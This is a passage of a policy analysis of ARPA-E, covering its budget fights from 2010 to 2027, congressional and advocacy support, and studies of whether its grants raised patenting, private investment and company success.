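ARPA-E's earlier SPARKS call also sought quick research projects. Its *Inspiring Generations of New Innovators to Impact Technologies in Energy 2026* invites early-career researchers to propose work on almost any energy technology, and some of the awards may help the agency design later programmes. If a small project fails within a year, a program director could avoid building a $30 million programme around the same idea.

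Faster decisions could be worse if they leave less time for outside review. Program directors often overruled reviewers' scores but relied on their written comments, and a proposal's one enthusiastic reviewer may have persuaded them to fund it.

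## Defending the budget, 2010 to 2026

Congress has given ARPA-E new money every year since fiscal 2011, including four years in a row when President Trump proposed closing it. But the agency has never received half of the $1 billion a year that the National Academies and the AEIC wanted, and for 2026 Congress cut its budget by almost a quarter.

### ARPA-E's budget year by year

The amounts below are in millions of dollars. The last column converts each appropriation into 2005 dollars using consumer prices. The appropriations from 2024 on and the last two requests come from the Department of Energy and from the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). The earlier figures are approximate.

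| Fiscal year | President's request | Appropriation | In 2005 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | none | 415 (400 from the stimulus) | 380 |
| 2010 | 10 | none | none |
| 2011 | 300 | 180 | 160 |
| 2012 | 550 | 275 | 230 |
| 2013 | 350 | 251 | 210 |
| 2014 | 379 | 280 | 230 |
| 2015 | 325 | 280 | 230 |
| 2016 | 325 | 291 | 240 |
| 2017 | 350 | 306 | 240 |
| 2018 | 20, to close the agency | 353 | 270 |
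| 2019 | 0 | 366 | 280 |
| 2020 | 0 | 425 | 320 |
| 2021 | 0 | 427 | 310 |
| 2022 | 500 | 450 | 300 |
| 2023 | 700 | 470 | 300 |
| 2024 | 650 | 460 | 290 |
| 2025 | 450 | 460 | 280 |
| 2026 | 200 | 350 | 210 |
| 2027 | 200 | undecided; House committee 300 | |

Adjusted for inflation and excluding stimulus money, ARPA-E's budget was highest in 2020, a year for which the President had requested nothing for the agency. Even then, it was only slightly above the $300 million the Academies had proposed for its first year.

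### After the stimulus

ARPA-E was funded by stimulus money in 2010 and needed a regular appropriation for 2011. By the time Congress settled that year's budget, Republicans had won control of the House on a promise to cut spending. President Obama had requested $300 million for the agency, and Congress provided $180 million. For 2012 he requested $550 million, and Congress provided half. In 2013, automatic cuts required by a 2011 budget law reduced funding for ARPA-E and most other domestic programmes by about 5 per cent.

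Obama requested about $2.6 billion for ARPA-E from 2011 to 2017, and Congress provided about $1.9 billion. That was enough for the agency to keep launching new programmes, but the AEIC's target would have required $7 billion over the same period, before inflation.

Spending in the larger energy research budget also fell back once DOE had committed its stimulus money, because Congress had provided the extra $6.8 billion as a single payment.

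### The promise to double spending

In November 2015, at the start of the Paris climate conference, twenty countries, including the United States, launched Mission Innovation and pledged to double their public spending on clean energy research within five years. For the United States, this meant raising spending from $6.4 billion in 2016 to $12.8 billion in 2021. Gates announced a group of private investors on the day of the launch.

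Obama asked Congress for a first increase of about a fifth, but he left office before the 2017 budget was settled. Neither his request nor his pledge bound Congress or the next President, who proposed deep cuts. Congress rejected most of the cuts and raised spending. By 2020 the federal total was just under $9 billion by the count in *Energizing America*. If the two counts are comparable, spending had risen by about 40 per cent with one year of the pledge left.

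The AEIC's target of $16 billion in 2005 dollars would be about $27 billion in 2026 dollars. The table compares most of the council's research targets with recent budgets, in billions of dollars, but leaves out the electricity grid.

| Programme | 2010, in 2005 dollars | AEIC target, in 2005 dollars | 2026, current dollars | 2026, in 2005 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic energy science | 1.47 | 2.6 | 2.68 | 1.6 |
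| Nuclear fusion | 0.38 | 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| Nuclear fission | 0.46 | 1.0 | 1.55 (2027 request) | 0.9 |
| Efficiency and renewables | 1.73 | 4.5 | 1.9 to 3.2 | 1.1 to 1.9 |
| Fossil energy | 0.58 | 1.3 | 0.65 | 0.4 |
| ARPA-E | 0 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.2 |

In the 2026 column, the figures for basic science, fusion and fission come from the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), and most of the others come from the Congressional Research Service. Efficiency and renewables are given as a range because two sources differ. The Congressional Research Service puts that office's 2026 budget at $1.9 billion, but Hill Heat's *Full committee markup of FY27 Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies* (2026) describes a proposed cut of $1.3 billion as 40 per cent, which implies a budget of about $3.2 billion. The higher figure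 probably includes money that Congress moved from an infrastructure law.

These programmes together had about $4.6 billion in 2010 and roughly $5 billion in 2026, both in 2005 dollars. The council's targets for them total $10.8 billion. The 2026 figure is, if anything, too high for this comparison, because the efficiency office's budget includes help for states to insulate homes and the fossil office now also covers geothermal energy. Only fusion passed its target, and the council had asked for almost no increase there. Fission came close.

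Demonstration projects did much better for a time. The 2021 infrastructure law provided more than $20 billion over five years for large clean energy demonstrations, such as hydrogen plants and carbon capture. The AEIC had wanted $20 billion over ten years for first-of-a-kind plants, so the amount Congress approved exceeded that part of the request even after inflation. But DOE had to choose projects, negotiate contracts and wait for companies to build, which gave a later administration time to try to take back unspent money. Trump's 2027 request would cancel $15.2 billion of unspent infrastructure money across DOE's programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service.

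### The attempts to abolish ARPA-E

In his first budget, for fiscal 2018, Trump requested $20 million to shut ARPA-E down. His administration argued that private companies were better placed to pay for new energy technology. President Bush had made a similar argument when he signed the law creating the agency. House appropriators agreed to end its funding, but Senate appropriators recommended $330 million, and the final law provided $353 million, more than the year before.

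For the next three years Trump requested no new money for the agency, and in two of those years he also proposed cancelling money it already had. Over the four years he asked for $20 million in total, and Congress appropriated nearly $1.6 billion.

One reason was the support of Lamar Alexander, the Republican senator who had asked the National Academies for their 2005 study. From 2015 until he retired in January 2021, he chaired the Senate subcommittee that writes DOE's spending bill. Another reason was that Congress raised its limits on both military and domestic spending in early 2018, so appropriators could increase ARPA-E's budget without taking money from another programme.

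In 2017 DOE withheld $91 million that Congress had appropriated for ARPA-E because the President had proposed closing the agency. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a President who wants to cancel funding must send Congress a special message, and can withhold the money for only 45 days unless Congress agrees. A budget request doesn't count as such a message. GAO ruled in December 2017 that DOE had broken the law, and the department released the money. Even a temporary hold harms a research agency, because applicants wait for decisions and program directors lose months of a three-year term.

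Congress renewed its support for ARPA-E and widened the agency's mission in the Energy Act of 2020, which Trump signed that December as part of a much larger spending law. The act did little to increase the agency's budget. It authorised $435 million for 2021, rising to about $760 million for 2025. Congress appropriated close to the authorised sum for 2021 but only $460 million for 2025, about 60 per cent of the authorised amount for that year.

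### The cuts of 2026 and 2027

Trump returned to office in January 2025. He had previously proposed eliminating ARPA-E, but his 2026 request proposed cutting its budget by 57 per cent, to $200 million. The Department of Energy called this a "fiscally responsible level" for risky research.

Money for projects would have fallen proportionally more than the total, from $420 million to $160 million, because the department kept $40 million for staff, contractors and other running costs, whose share of the budget would have grown from 9 to 20 per cent. The department planned to reduce the staff from 67 to 58 and to launch up to four new programmes. It described the agency's work in the administration's terms, as research that would produce "reliable, firm power" and restore American "energy dominance".

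The House proposed $350 million for ARPA-E. In November 2025, the Republican majority on the Senate subcommittee posted its own bill without Democratic agreement or a committee vote, according to *Senate Appropriators Release Fiscal Year 2026 Energy Funding Bill* (Noll, Ross and colleagues, 2025). The final law, which Trump signed on 23 January 2026, gave ARPA-E $350 million, which was $150 million more than he had requested and $110 million less than the year before.

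The President's 2027 request, sent to Congress on 3 April 2026, was again $200 million. It would direct the agency towards the administration's priorities, including artificial intelligence and fusion fuels, according to *President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of Energy*, a summary by the mechanical engineers' society ASME. The House Appropriations Committee approved $300 million. If that figure becomes law, ARPA-E's budget will have fallen by more than a third in two years, although Congress will have given it more than the President requested in both years.

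The 2027 budget was still unsettled in early December 2026. Senate appropriators had released their draft energy bill on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, and a stopgap law was due to expire on 11 December. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* found that the Senate drafts kept most civilian research accounts close to their 2026 levels. The drafts also added reporting requirements, partly because members of both chambers worried that agencies were delaying or redirecting money Congress had given them, a problem ARPA-E had also faced in 2017.

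### Who defended the agency

ARPA-E's supporters could show many legislators a project near home. By 2026 the agency had funded more than 1,700 projects in nearly every state, at universities, small businesses and national laboratories. The Association of American Universities (AAU), which represents large research universities, makes use of this in a two-page sheet for legislators, AAU's *ARPA-E* (2026). It describes six companies and links most of them to particular universities or laboratories:

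- Fervo Energy, which drills for geothermal heat, had early help from Stanford and Berkeley National Laboratory.
- A Georgia Tech professor co-founded the battery materials company Sila Nanotechnologies.
- Solid Power, another battery company, came out of the University of Colorado Boulder.
- Niron Magnetics, which plans to make strong magnets without rare earth metals, came out of the University of Minnesota.

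A Minnesota senator who knows little about energy research can see from the sheet that ARPA-E helped a university in the state produce a company that is now building a factory.

The sheet also gives totals of 173 companies, 1,240 patents and $15.2 billion in private follow-on funding, against $4.21 billion from the agency. These figures count what happened after the grants but don't show that the grants caused it. They are useful in a budget fight because a legislator can repeat them in one sentence. Some of the text seems to be reused from year to year, since the March 2026 version still says that Sila expects to start production in 2025.

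Much of the first page of the AAU sheet is about competition with China. According to AAU, China's public spending on energy research and demonstration has grown by an average of 12 per cent a year since 2009 and has nearly caught up with American spending. The sheet never mentions climate change. The AEIC made a similar choice in 2010. The omission suits an administration that wants more energy of most kinds but has requested no money for wind or solar research.

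Conservative groups made a similar case. C3 Solutions, which promotes market-based climate and energy policy, published a favourable paper, *ARPA-E*, in September 2026. It opens with the agency's own slogan, that other nations will lead in energy innovation if America doesn't. ClearPath, another conservative group, also supported the agency. Such support matters most when Republicans control Congress, because a Republican appropriator can cite it when opposing a Republican President's budget request. The AEIC's business leaders had also kept asking for more money for ARPA-E through Trump's first term.

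The National Academies added their support in August 2026, in a review that Congress had ordered in the Energy Act of 2020. Hiar (2026), in *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*, called it a strong endorsement. The review found that the agency's grants test a technology well enough for larger funders to take over. Several of its main figures match those the universities had published five months earlier, so both sets probably come from the same records and don't confirm each other. The review came out after the House committee had approved its cut but before the Senate's draft and the final negotiations.

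Breakthrough Energy, Bill Gates's organisation and one of the richest members of this coalition, had employed lobbyists and funded allied groups. It closed its policy arm in March 2025, about two months before Trump requested the 57 per cent cut. Other groups still defended the budget, but none had Gates's wealth behind them.

Breakthrough's departure may have made little difference to the 2026 cut, and the budget record can't separate it from the other possible causes. Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers in 2018 and 2026, yet Congress raised ARPA-E's budget by 15 per cent in 2018 and cut it by 24 per cent in 2026. By 2026 Alexander had also retired, and less new money was available because the whole energy and water spending law grew by only about 1 per cent. Trump's request had changed too. In 2018 he wanted to abolish the agency, so legislators who opposed him had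 to keep it open. In 2026 he no longer asked for abolition, and they could accept a large cut and still claim to have saved the agency.

### Whether small size helped

Closing ARPA-E would have saved about $300 million in 2018, roughly 1 per cent of DOE's budget, so an appropriator could restore its funding without giving up much elsewhere. The agency also had no laboratories or long construction projects that could run over budget, and its grants were too small for most failures to attract attention.

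The same features limited ARPA-E's support. The agency's $4.21 billion comes to about $2.5 million per project, or $5 million a year for each state if divided evenly. Most recipients have a grant for two or three years and no promise of another, so they have less reason to campaign for the next budget than people whose jobs depend on it. The Office of Science pays for ten national laboratories and 28 large research facilities that scientists and companies across the country use, so legislators can identify where a cut would put permanent jobs at risk.

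The American Geophysical Union (AGU 2025) set out the 2026 budget request and the House bill side by side, in millions of dollars, which allows a rough comparison.

| Programme | 2025 | 2026 request | 2026 House bill | Share of the proposed cut that the House reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Science | 8,240 | 7,092 | 8,400 | all of it, plus an increase |
| ARPA-E | 460 | 200 | 350 | 58 per cent |
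| Efficiency and renewable energy | 3,460 | 888 | 1,850 | 37 per cent |

ARPA-E did worse than the Office of Science and better than the renewables office, which had over seven times its budget. This order fits the programmes' politics better than their size. If small size were the main protection, ARPA-E should have done better than both of the larger programmes. But House Republicans were friendlier to basic science than to renewable energy, and ARPA-E funds some of each party's preferred technologies.

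ARPA-E's small size probably helped it survive from 2018 to 2021, when the choice was whether to close it, but was much less help in getting it a larger budget. President Biden requested $650 million and then $700 million, and Congress appropriated less than $500 million each time, while putting many billions into energy demonstrations. The advocates had won ARPA-E a lasting place in the budget but had not persuaded Congress that it should be one of DOE's larger programmes.

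## Judging whether ARPA-E's grants worked

The teams that ARPA-E funded have patented more than most comparable energy researchers, and private investors have put several times as much money into them as the agency has spent. It is much harder to say how much of this they would have managed without the agency. Researchers have compared funded teams with other DOE grant holders, similar companies and applicants the agency turned down, and ARPA-E looks much better in some comparisons than in others.

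### The agency's own count

The AAU sheet for legislators compares ARPA-E's $4.21 billion in grants with the $15.2 billion that projects later raised from private investors. That is about $3.60 of private money for every dollar from the agency.

The ratio of later private investment to grant money isn't a return on public money, because it includes any investment the companies would have raised without the grants. Suppose an agency gives $100 million to 40 companies, which go on to raise $360 million. If they would have raised $300 million anyway, the grants brought in only $60 million, or 60 cents for each public dollar. Some of that $60 million might otherwise have gone to other clean energy companies.

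Private investment is also a cost of developing a technology. The public gains only when someone sells cheaper or cleaner energy as a result. But $50 million that investors lose on a failed company adds as much to total private investment as $50 million they put into a successful one.

The total keeps growing long after the agency has spent its money. The table gives counts from an ARPA-E fact sheet (2024), AAU, and a September 2026 paper by C3 Solutions.

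| Date of count | ARPA-E funding | Private follow-on funding | Ratio | New companies | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $3.68bn | $11.8bn | 3.2 | 150 | 1,073 |
| March 2026 | $4.21bn | $15.2bn | 3.6 | 173 | 1,240 |
| September 2026 | $4.3bn | nearly $20bn | about 4.6 | 181 | not given |

The ratio rises because companies that won grants years ago are still raising money, while a new grant lowers it at first. It would probably keep rising for years even if Congress closed the agency. By C3 Solutions' count, all the money raised went to 293 of about 1,750 projects, or one in six.

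News reports on the National Academies' 2026 review of the agency gave different funding totals. Hiar reported the same $15.2 billion as the universities, but Grist reported more than $20 billion in additional funding, along with more than 1,400 patents. Later data may explain part of the gap but can't easily explain all of it, because Grist's August figure is higher than the private total that C3 Solutions gave in September. Grist didn't describe the money as private, so its figure may include later government grants, which ARPA-E tracks separately.

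ARPA-E sometimes says that its grants caused follow-on funding. In an April fact sheet, ARPA-E (2026) wrote that its $134 million for commercial fusion had "catalyzed" more than $1.5 billion in private money, a ratio of 11 to 1. The fact sheet also puts total private backing for fusion companies at $10 billion, so the follow-on funding it counts is about 15 per cent of the total. The early grants may have made the whole field more attractive to investors, or investors may have had their own reasons to back fusion and might have funded the agency's companies without the grants. The 11 to 1 ratio is consistent with both explanations.

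### The 2017 assessment

The National Academies' first evaluation covered the agency's first six years. The committee studied agency records and public data, attended agency events, consulted current and former staff, and wrote case studies. It also hired Anna Goldstein as a consultant to compare ARPA-E's awards with those of DOE's Office of Science and its efficiency and renewables office. Goldstein left out projects that national laboratories led. The National Academies reported these results:

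| Measure | ARPA-E | Office of Science | Efficiency and renewables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards with at least one publication | 44% | 27% | 18% |
| Awards with at least one patent | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| Award money per patent | $8.2m | $18.1m | $28.4m |

Some of ARPA-E's lead came from the size of its awards. After Goldstein adjusted for award size, project length, recipient type and year, ARPA-E's teams published at the same rate as the Office of Science's. They still published more than the efficiency office's teams and patented more than the teams of either office. Their patents also contained more claims than those of either office, and were more likely to be cited by other inventors than the efficiency office's patents were.

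The three offices do different work, which limits the comparison. A physicist with a grant from the Office of Science may discover something important that nobody can patent. The efficiency office pays for some work on getting existing technology into use, which may not involve an invention. A low cost per patent fits what Congress wanted from ARPA-E, but it doesn't show that ARPA-E's money did more good than the other offices'.

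Results also varied within the agency. Sixty per cent of the projects in BEEST, the electric car battery programme, had produced a patent, while most programmes had produced none. Projects took four years on average to get a patent, and many had not been running that long. Large established companies did worst on these measures, though they often keep inventions secret and pay for development themselves.

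The case studies covered the SWITCHES programme, a group of electricity storage projects and ten individual projects, some of which ARPA-E had cancelled. SWITCHES funded 14 projects on new materials for the transistors that control electric power. Nearly all such transistors are made of silicon, which wastes more and more energy as the voltage rises above 400 to 500 volts. Eleven projects worked on gallium nitride, two on diamond and one on silicon carbide.

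The committee thought the programme could transform power electronics and praised its mix of materials, devices and teams. Staff were in contact with each project at least ten times a year and cancelled two of the 14 within two years. But hardly any major manufacturers took part, so there might be nobody to make the devices if the research succeeded. Critics had raised a similar concern before ARPA-E existed, that it would have no ready buyer for its inventions.

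University teams valued the agency's commercial advice, but some companies that already knew how to develop and sell products did not find it helpful. The committee suggested making full commercial plans optional.

A National Academies committee that assessed ARPA-E concluded that the agency "is not failing and is not in need of reform". It reported that about half the projects had published research and a quarter had received follow-on funding. None had transformed an energy market, but the committee had not expected any to, because it had only about three years of completed projects to examine and new energy technologies usually take decades to spread. It compared them to magnetic tape and disks, which took more than 40 years to become a cheaper way to store information than paper.

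The verdict is weaker than it sounds because, as the committee explained, it could draw strong conclusions so early only if an agency was doing very badly or was in some other extreme situation. The committee also did not compare ARPA-E's benefits with its costs or with other uses of the money, because the data didn't exist. It urged the agency to start tracking its projects for at least ten years after their grants ended, since waiting would make the information harder to collect.

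### Startups with and without a grant

Three years later, Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues looked for a better comparison in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*. They collected data on 1,287 US clean technology companies founded between 2005 and 2010, including 25 that ARPA-E had funded in 2010. The rest were rejected ARPA-E applicants, companies with grants from the efficiency and renewables office, and companies with neither connection.

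The 25 funded startups were unusual even before they received grants. Nine of them (36 per cent) worked on energy storage, compared with 6 per cent of all the companies, and 14 had already raised venture capital. Simply comparing averages would therefore have mixed the effect of the grant with these existing differences.

The researchers dealt with this partly by matching. They sorted companies into 19 fields and compared only those in the same field and age group that also matched on whether they had filed a patent and whether they had raised venture capital before 2010. For example, they would compare a battery company founded in 2007 that had a patent but no venture capital only with others that had the same profile. This left 238 companies, including 23 of the 25 that ARPA-E had funded. They then used regression to adjust for the number of earlier patents and the amount of earlier venture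 capital, because the matching had covered only whether a company had any.

The table gives the matched results comparing ARPA-E's companies with those that had neither connection. The last two intervals were calculated from the study's coefficients and standard errors.

| Outcome | Coefficient | Ratio | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed, 2011 to 2014 | 0.793 | 2.2 times as many | 1.5 to 3.2 |
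| Venture capital raised, 2011 to 2017 | 0.643 | 1.9 times as much | 0.7 to 5.1 |
| Acquisition or stock market listing | −0.330 | 0.7 times the odds | 0.2 to 2.5 |
| Survival to the end of 2019 | 0.308 | 1.4 times the odds | 0.4 to 4.8 |

The regression uses logarithms, so the patent coefficient of 0.793 converts to a ratio of e^0.793, or about 2.2. If a similar company without a grant filed four patents, a company with one would be expected to file about nine. The standard error is 0.196, so the 95% confidence interval for the coefficient (1.96 standard errors either side) runs from 0.409 to 1.177. That converts to a ratio between 1.5 and 3.2, or six to 13 patents in the same example. The whole interval is above 1, the ratio that would mean no difference.

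The data don't establish whether ARPA-E's companies raised more or less venture capital than similar companies. If a similar company raised $10 million, the best estimate for an ARPA-E company is $19 million, but the data are compatible with anything from $7 million to $51 million. In the full sample, without matching, the best estimate was that ARPA-E's companies raised only 5 per cent more.

Goldstein and colleagues therefore detected no business advantage for ARPA-E's companies over other clean technology companies, but there may have been one, since a study with 25 funded companies could miss even a large effect. Companies with grants from the efficiency office raised an estimated 1.8 times as much venture capital as their peers. This was slightly less than the estimate for ARPA-E's companies, but the advantage was statistically significant because results varied less among the efficiency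 office's companies.

However, companies funded by the efficiency office did not patent more than their peers, which suggests that money alone doesn't explain why ARPA-E's companies patented more. The agency's close management may have helped them invent more. It may also have encouraged them to file more patents on the same work, since ARPA-E publicises its patent count. Norman Augustine, who chaired the committee that proposed the agency, told Physics Today that some organisations file four or five patents where one would do.

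Other supporters of the agency objected to the business results. David Danielson, ARPA-E's first program director, said the study had missed $230 million of venture capital raised by the funded startups. It also left out companies that grew out of university projects, such as the battery company QuantumScape. Adding the missing money, along with QuantumScape and four other spinoffs, would have nearly doubled the total. Goldstein replied that the study covered only companies that already existed at the time of the award so that it could compare similar companies.

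A full account of what ARPA-E achieved should include the spinoffs, but adding them only to the agency's side would make the comparison unfair, because the databases probably missed some of the other companies' money too. Danielson, who by then worked for Breakthrough Energy Ventures, an investor in ten ARPA-E startups, counted more failures among the 25 than Goldstein had. He also regarded most acquisitions as failures, because a struggling startup often sells its technology for less than it cost to develop.

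Danielson preferred to judge ARPA-E by its biggest successes, which makes sense for an agency that takes big risks. In 2020, three companies it had backed were worth about $8.5 billion together, two and a half times everything the agency had spent, and he loosely compared this to a 19 per cent annual return for taxpayers. But the $8.5 billion belonged to the companies' shareholders, who had invested their own money, and the calculation assumes that the companies would have been worth nothing without ARPA-E.

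### Why awardees did better than rejected applicants

ARPA-E's companies look far more successful when compared with the applicants it rejected. Among companies with matched profiles, rejected applicants raised about a tenth as much venture capital as other clean technology companies and were less likely to survive. Combining this venture capital estimate with the one for funded companies implies that funded companies raised nearly 18 times as much as similar rejected ones.

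A grant of a few million dollars is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Program directors choose projects by judgment and may recognise a strong team or a promising design that doesn't show up in counts of patents and past investment. Companies with those strengths would have done better than the rejected ones even without the money.

Goldstein and colleagues give reasons to doubt that selection explains everything. They included only rejected applicants that ARPA-E had publicly "encouraged", which suggests that these were among the better ones. They also adjusted for earlier patents and investment. ARPA-E says it looks for risky projects, which investors might avoid. The researchers also suggest that companies that apply to ARPA-E may have plans that are riskier or need more capital than most. The grants could then have helped the winners catch up with ordinary clean technology companies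 while the rejected applicants fell behind. This would be a real benefit and would still produce the result in the table.

But the encouraged applicants may not have been the strongest of those rejected. They came from a list of 100 unfunded projects on ARPA-E's website, compared with 565 rejected applications in all. Applicants had to agree to be listed, and the list was meant to help them find partners. A company that had already found money elsewhere had less reason to join, so the list may have contained too many struggling companies. Being publicly listed as unfunded could also have deterred some investors.

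A lottery could separate the effect of the grant from the effect of selection. Suppose a program director has chosen seven battery projects, has money for two more, and thinks six of the remaining applicants are equally good. The agency could draw two of the six at random and follow all six for ten years. It could still reject weak proposals and fund the ones it was sure about, but it would need many such draws to learn much.

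### The 2026 review

The National Academies' second review of ARPA-E relied partly on comparing funded companies with unsuccessful applicants. The funded companies had more patents and follow-on funding in the years after their awards, according to the Academies' announcement of the review, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026). This result agrees with the 2020 study and covers a longer period, but it doesn't show that funded companies did better than clean energy companies that never applied.

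The review also examined whether other inventors moved into the areas ARPA-E funded. According to C3 Solutions, patents clustered significantly more around the technology after about 40 per cent of awards, with no significant change after just over half. Grist described this as other companies copying a technology once a startup had proved it could work.

If ARPA-E's grants lead other companies to patent more, counting only the companies it funded understates its benefits, because producing knowledge that rivals can use is one of the main reasons for public research funding. But program directors look for fields that are about to make rapid progress, so patents in a well-chosen field would increase even if the grants had influenced nobody.

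The committee found that the agency's hiring had changed. Lowry reports that newer recruits were more often late in their careers or from national laboratories, and fewer had worked only in industry. A large majority of program directors had never held a role at a startup. This could weaken the ARPA model, which depends on program directors who know what investors and customers want and are willing to take risks. The committee recommended recruiting from a wider range of backgrounds and rewarding staff for taking risks. It also asked the agency to publish more of what it learned from projects that missed their milestones.

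The committee's largest financial proposal was to raise annual spending on SCALEUP from about $40 million to $120 million. SCALEUP gives bigger awards to earlier grant winners. The committee wanted Congress to add the increase to the agency's budget so that it would not reduce funding for new ideas. If every award were the maximum $20 million, the program could fund six companies a year instead of two.

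The proposal has little chance under the administration's plans. In its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the Department of Energy requests $160 million for all of ARPA-E's projects, which has to cover SCALEUP, an open call and up to two new programmes.

The evidence that companies struggle at this stage is stronger than the evidence that SCALEUP solves the problem. The committee said that energy companies have few other sources of money at this point, and the 2020 study found that extra patents did not bring a detectable business advantage. But investors may refuse to pay for a factory because the risk is too large for them or because they don't think the product will sell. A public award helps in the first case but may only postpone failure in the second.

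### Fervo, Form Energy and Natron

Fervo Energy is probably ARPA-E's best-known recent success. Two Stanford colleagues founded it in 2017 to reach underground heat with drilling methods from the oil and gas industry. In spring 2026 it became the first company of its kind to go public, and Grist reports that it is making deals with Google to power data centres in Nevada.

ARPA-E played a small part in Fervo's development. The EFI Foundation's *Fervo and X-Energy* (2026) lists two ARPA-E grants to Fervo, $1.18 million in 2019 and $4.5 million in 2022. Fervo used the first to work out how water moves through cracks deep underground, with fibre-optic cables and equipment that sends tiny vibrations into the rock. C3 Solutions, which supports the agency, says that Fervo developed much of its main drilling technology with private money and that ARPA-E was never the main backer of its large pilot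 plants. Another part of DOE had already awarded Fervo $2 million in 2018.

The grants paid for research that may have solved a problem no investor would have funded. They can't account for all of Fervo's later value, but every private dollar counts equally in the follow-on funding total.

The EFI Foundation cites Fervo and X-energy, a nuclear reactor company that went public at about the same time, and concludes that such technologies need early federal support. Both companies were chosen after they had succeeded, so these examples don't show how many others received similar support and failed. X-energy and TerraPower were also the two winners of DOE's reactor demonstration awards in 2020, so most of X-energy's federal support came from a much larger programme than ARPA-E.

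Grist also counts Form Energy as a success. Its iron-air batteries store electricity for several days, which could help a power grid through long periods with little wind or sun. This is closer to what Congress wanted from ARPA-E than another small improvement in lithium-ion batteries. Whether the batteries count as transformational depends on whether power companies buy enough of them to replace gas-fired plants.

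Natron Energy, which won $19.9 million through SCALEUP for its sodium-ion battery assembly line, had passed more of the agency's tests than most companies. In 2024 it announced plans for a $1.4 billion factory in Rocky Mount, North Carolina, but it could not find investors for the project and closed in 2025.

Grist blames President Trump's re-election, which made investors less interested in electric vehicles. Cheap lithium-ion batteries also made it harder for any company to sell a rival kind. Whatever the main cause, the next step would have cost 70 times as much as the SCALEUP award, so investors still faced most of the risk even with a working assembly line.

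One company's closure is weak evidence against an agency that expects many of its projects to fail. At about $2.5 million per project, 100 projects cost $250 million, and a single technology worth $1 billion to the country would more than cover that. By the same reasoning, Fervo's stock market listing doesn't prove that the other projects were worth funding. The three companies are more useful for showing the limits of ARPA-E's influence, since it could help answer a technical question for Fervo but couldn't create a market for Natron.

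### Whether private money would have been enough

Some critics say investors would have paid for much of the work ARPA-E funded. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that too many early grants went to companies that had already raised private money for similar technology, according to The Independent's *Donald Trump's plan to scrap key climate change research institute*.

The 2020 study supports the factual part of this claim. Of the startups ARPA-E funded in 2010, 56 per cent had already raised venture capital, while 18 per cent of rejected applicants had private funding. If the agency meant to fund companies that nobody else would support, it often chose the wrong ones.

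Investors who back a company may still refuse to fund some of its projects. A battery company's backers might pay to improve its existing cell but not spend $3 million on a new chemistry that will probably fail. Goldstein and colleagues cite interviews by GAO in which investment firms said they "generally do not fund projects that rely on unproven technologies". One public company said an ARPA-E project would not qualify for internal funding because management required a return of at least 20 per cent a year.

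These statements come from people who might benefit from public grants, but they fit how venture capital works, since investors usually want their money back within several years. European studies have generally found that public research grants do not simply replace companies' own spending. A British study cited in the 2020 paper found that small firms spent more on research after getting support, while larger firms spent less. This is a reason to be more sceptical of grants to large companies than to startups.

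The Trump administration has taken both sides on whether the private sector could do ARPA-E's work. When it tried to close the agency in 2017, it said private companies were better placed to do the work. Its 2027 budget document describes the agency's projects as "too early in the development process for private sector support", while asking Congress to cut the agency's budget by 43 per cent.

### Who paid for and supplied the evidence

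The main evaluations are not fully independent of the agency or of each other. The National Academies proposed ARPA-E and later reviewed it, although different committees carried out the reviews. DOE and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for the 2017 assessment, according to the National Academies, and ARPA-E funded the 2026 one.

The National Academies also disclosed conflicts of interest for two members of the 2026 committee. Héctor Abruña advised an investment firm that had put money into companies with ARPA-E grants. Karma Sawyer, who had worked at ARPA-E, managed staff at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory who were receiving ARPA-E funding. The Academies said they could not find anyone with the same expertise who had no conflict. That is plausible in a small field, and two members don't control a committee, but the conflicts are a reason to trust the review's data more than its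 praise.

Goldstein supplied the main statistical comparison for the 2017 assessment and led the 2020 study, so the two are not independent confirmations. Despite her role in the earlier assessment, she published the least flattering result about the agency's startups.

Much of the information about later success comes from the companies themselves. The DOE Office of Inspector General examined 20 awards that had reported 62 inventions in a June 2026 audit of ARPA-E's rule that recipients manufacture their inventions in the United States. Recipients must report each year for at least ten years on how they are using these inventions. Two awards had no reports for three inventions, and two others had gaps in the reports for another three. ARPA-E had not checked whether the reports it received were accurate.

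The auditors also found no record of site visits for nine of the 20 awards. Staff had made no visits for seven of them, citing reasons such as the pandemic and the 2019 government shutdown. For the other two, staff said they had visited but had no documents to prove it. The auditors chose the 20 awards by judgment, so the results don't give an error rate for the whole agency. The auditors found no unreported inventions, and they did not examine the follow-on funding total.

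Still, the missing reports are the kind of long-term information that the Academies urged ARPA-E in 2017 to collect. The agency accepted the auditors' recommendation, and one of its teams is now checking that the products in companies' reports exist.

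## Judging whether the advocacy worked

Federal spending on energy research rose by about 40 per cent between 2016 and 2020, after years of campaigning for a bigger budget, but that doesn't show that the campaigning caused the rise. Measuring its effect would require knowing what budget Congress would have passed without it, which nobody can observe.

### Rival explanations

Higher oil prices can increase research budgets on their own, as they did in many rich countries after 1973, according to the OECD's *A familiar crisis, a familiar mistake* (2026). Recessions can have the same effect, as when the 2009 stimulus law paid for ARPA-E's first grants. Competition with China gives both parties a reason to fund research. A single well-placed legislator can also protect a small agency, as Lamar Alexander seems to have done for ARPA-E.

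Advocates also choose when to campaign, which distorts before-and-after comparisons. The charity Founders Pledge gave more than $1 million to climate policy groups right after Joe Biden won the 2020 election, because it expected the new administration to spend boldly. According to its *Climate Fund Impact Report* (2025), it gave several million dollars in 2025 to groups defending US energy innovation, because the Trump administration was trying to cut it. Anyone who compared only these grants and federal budgets would give the charity too much credit for the first period and blame it for the second.

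Advocacy can also work through the other causes of a larger budget. The AEIC compared American research spending with China's, so a senator who voted for an increase out of fear of China might have got that fear from the council.

### What moves energy research budgets

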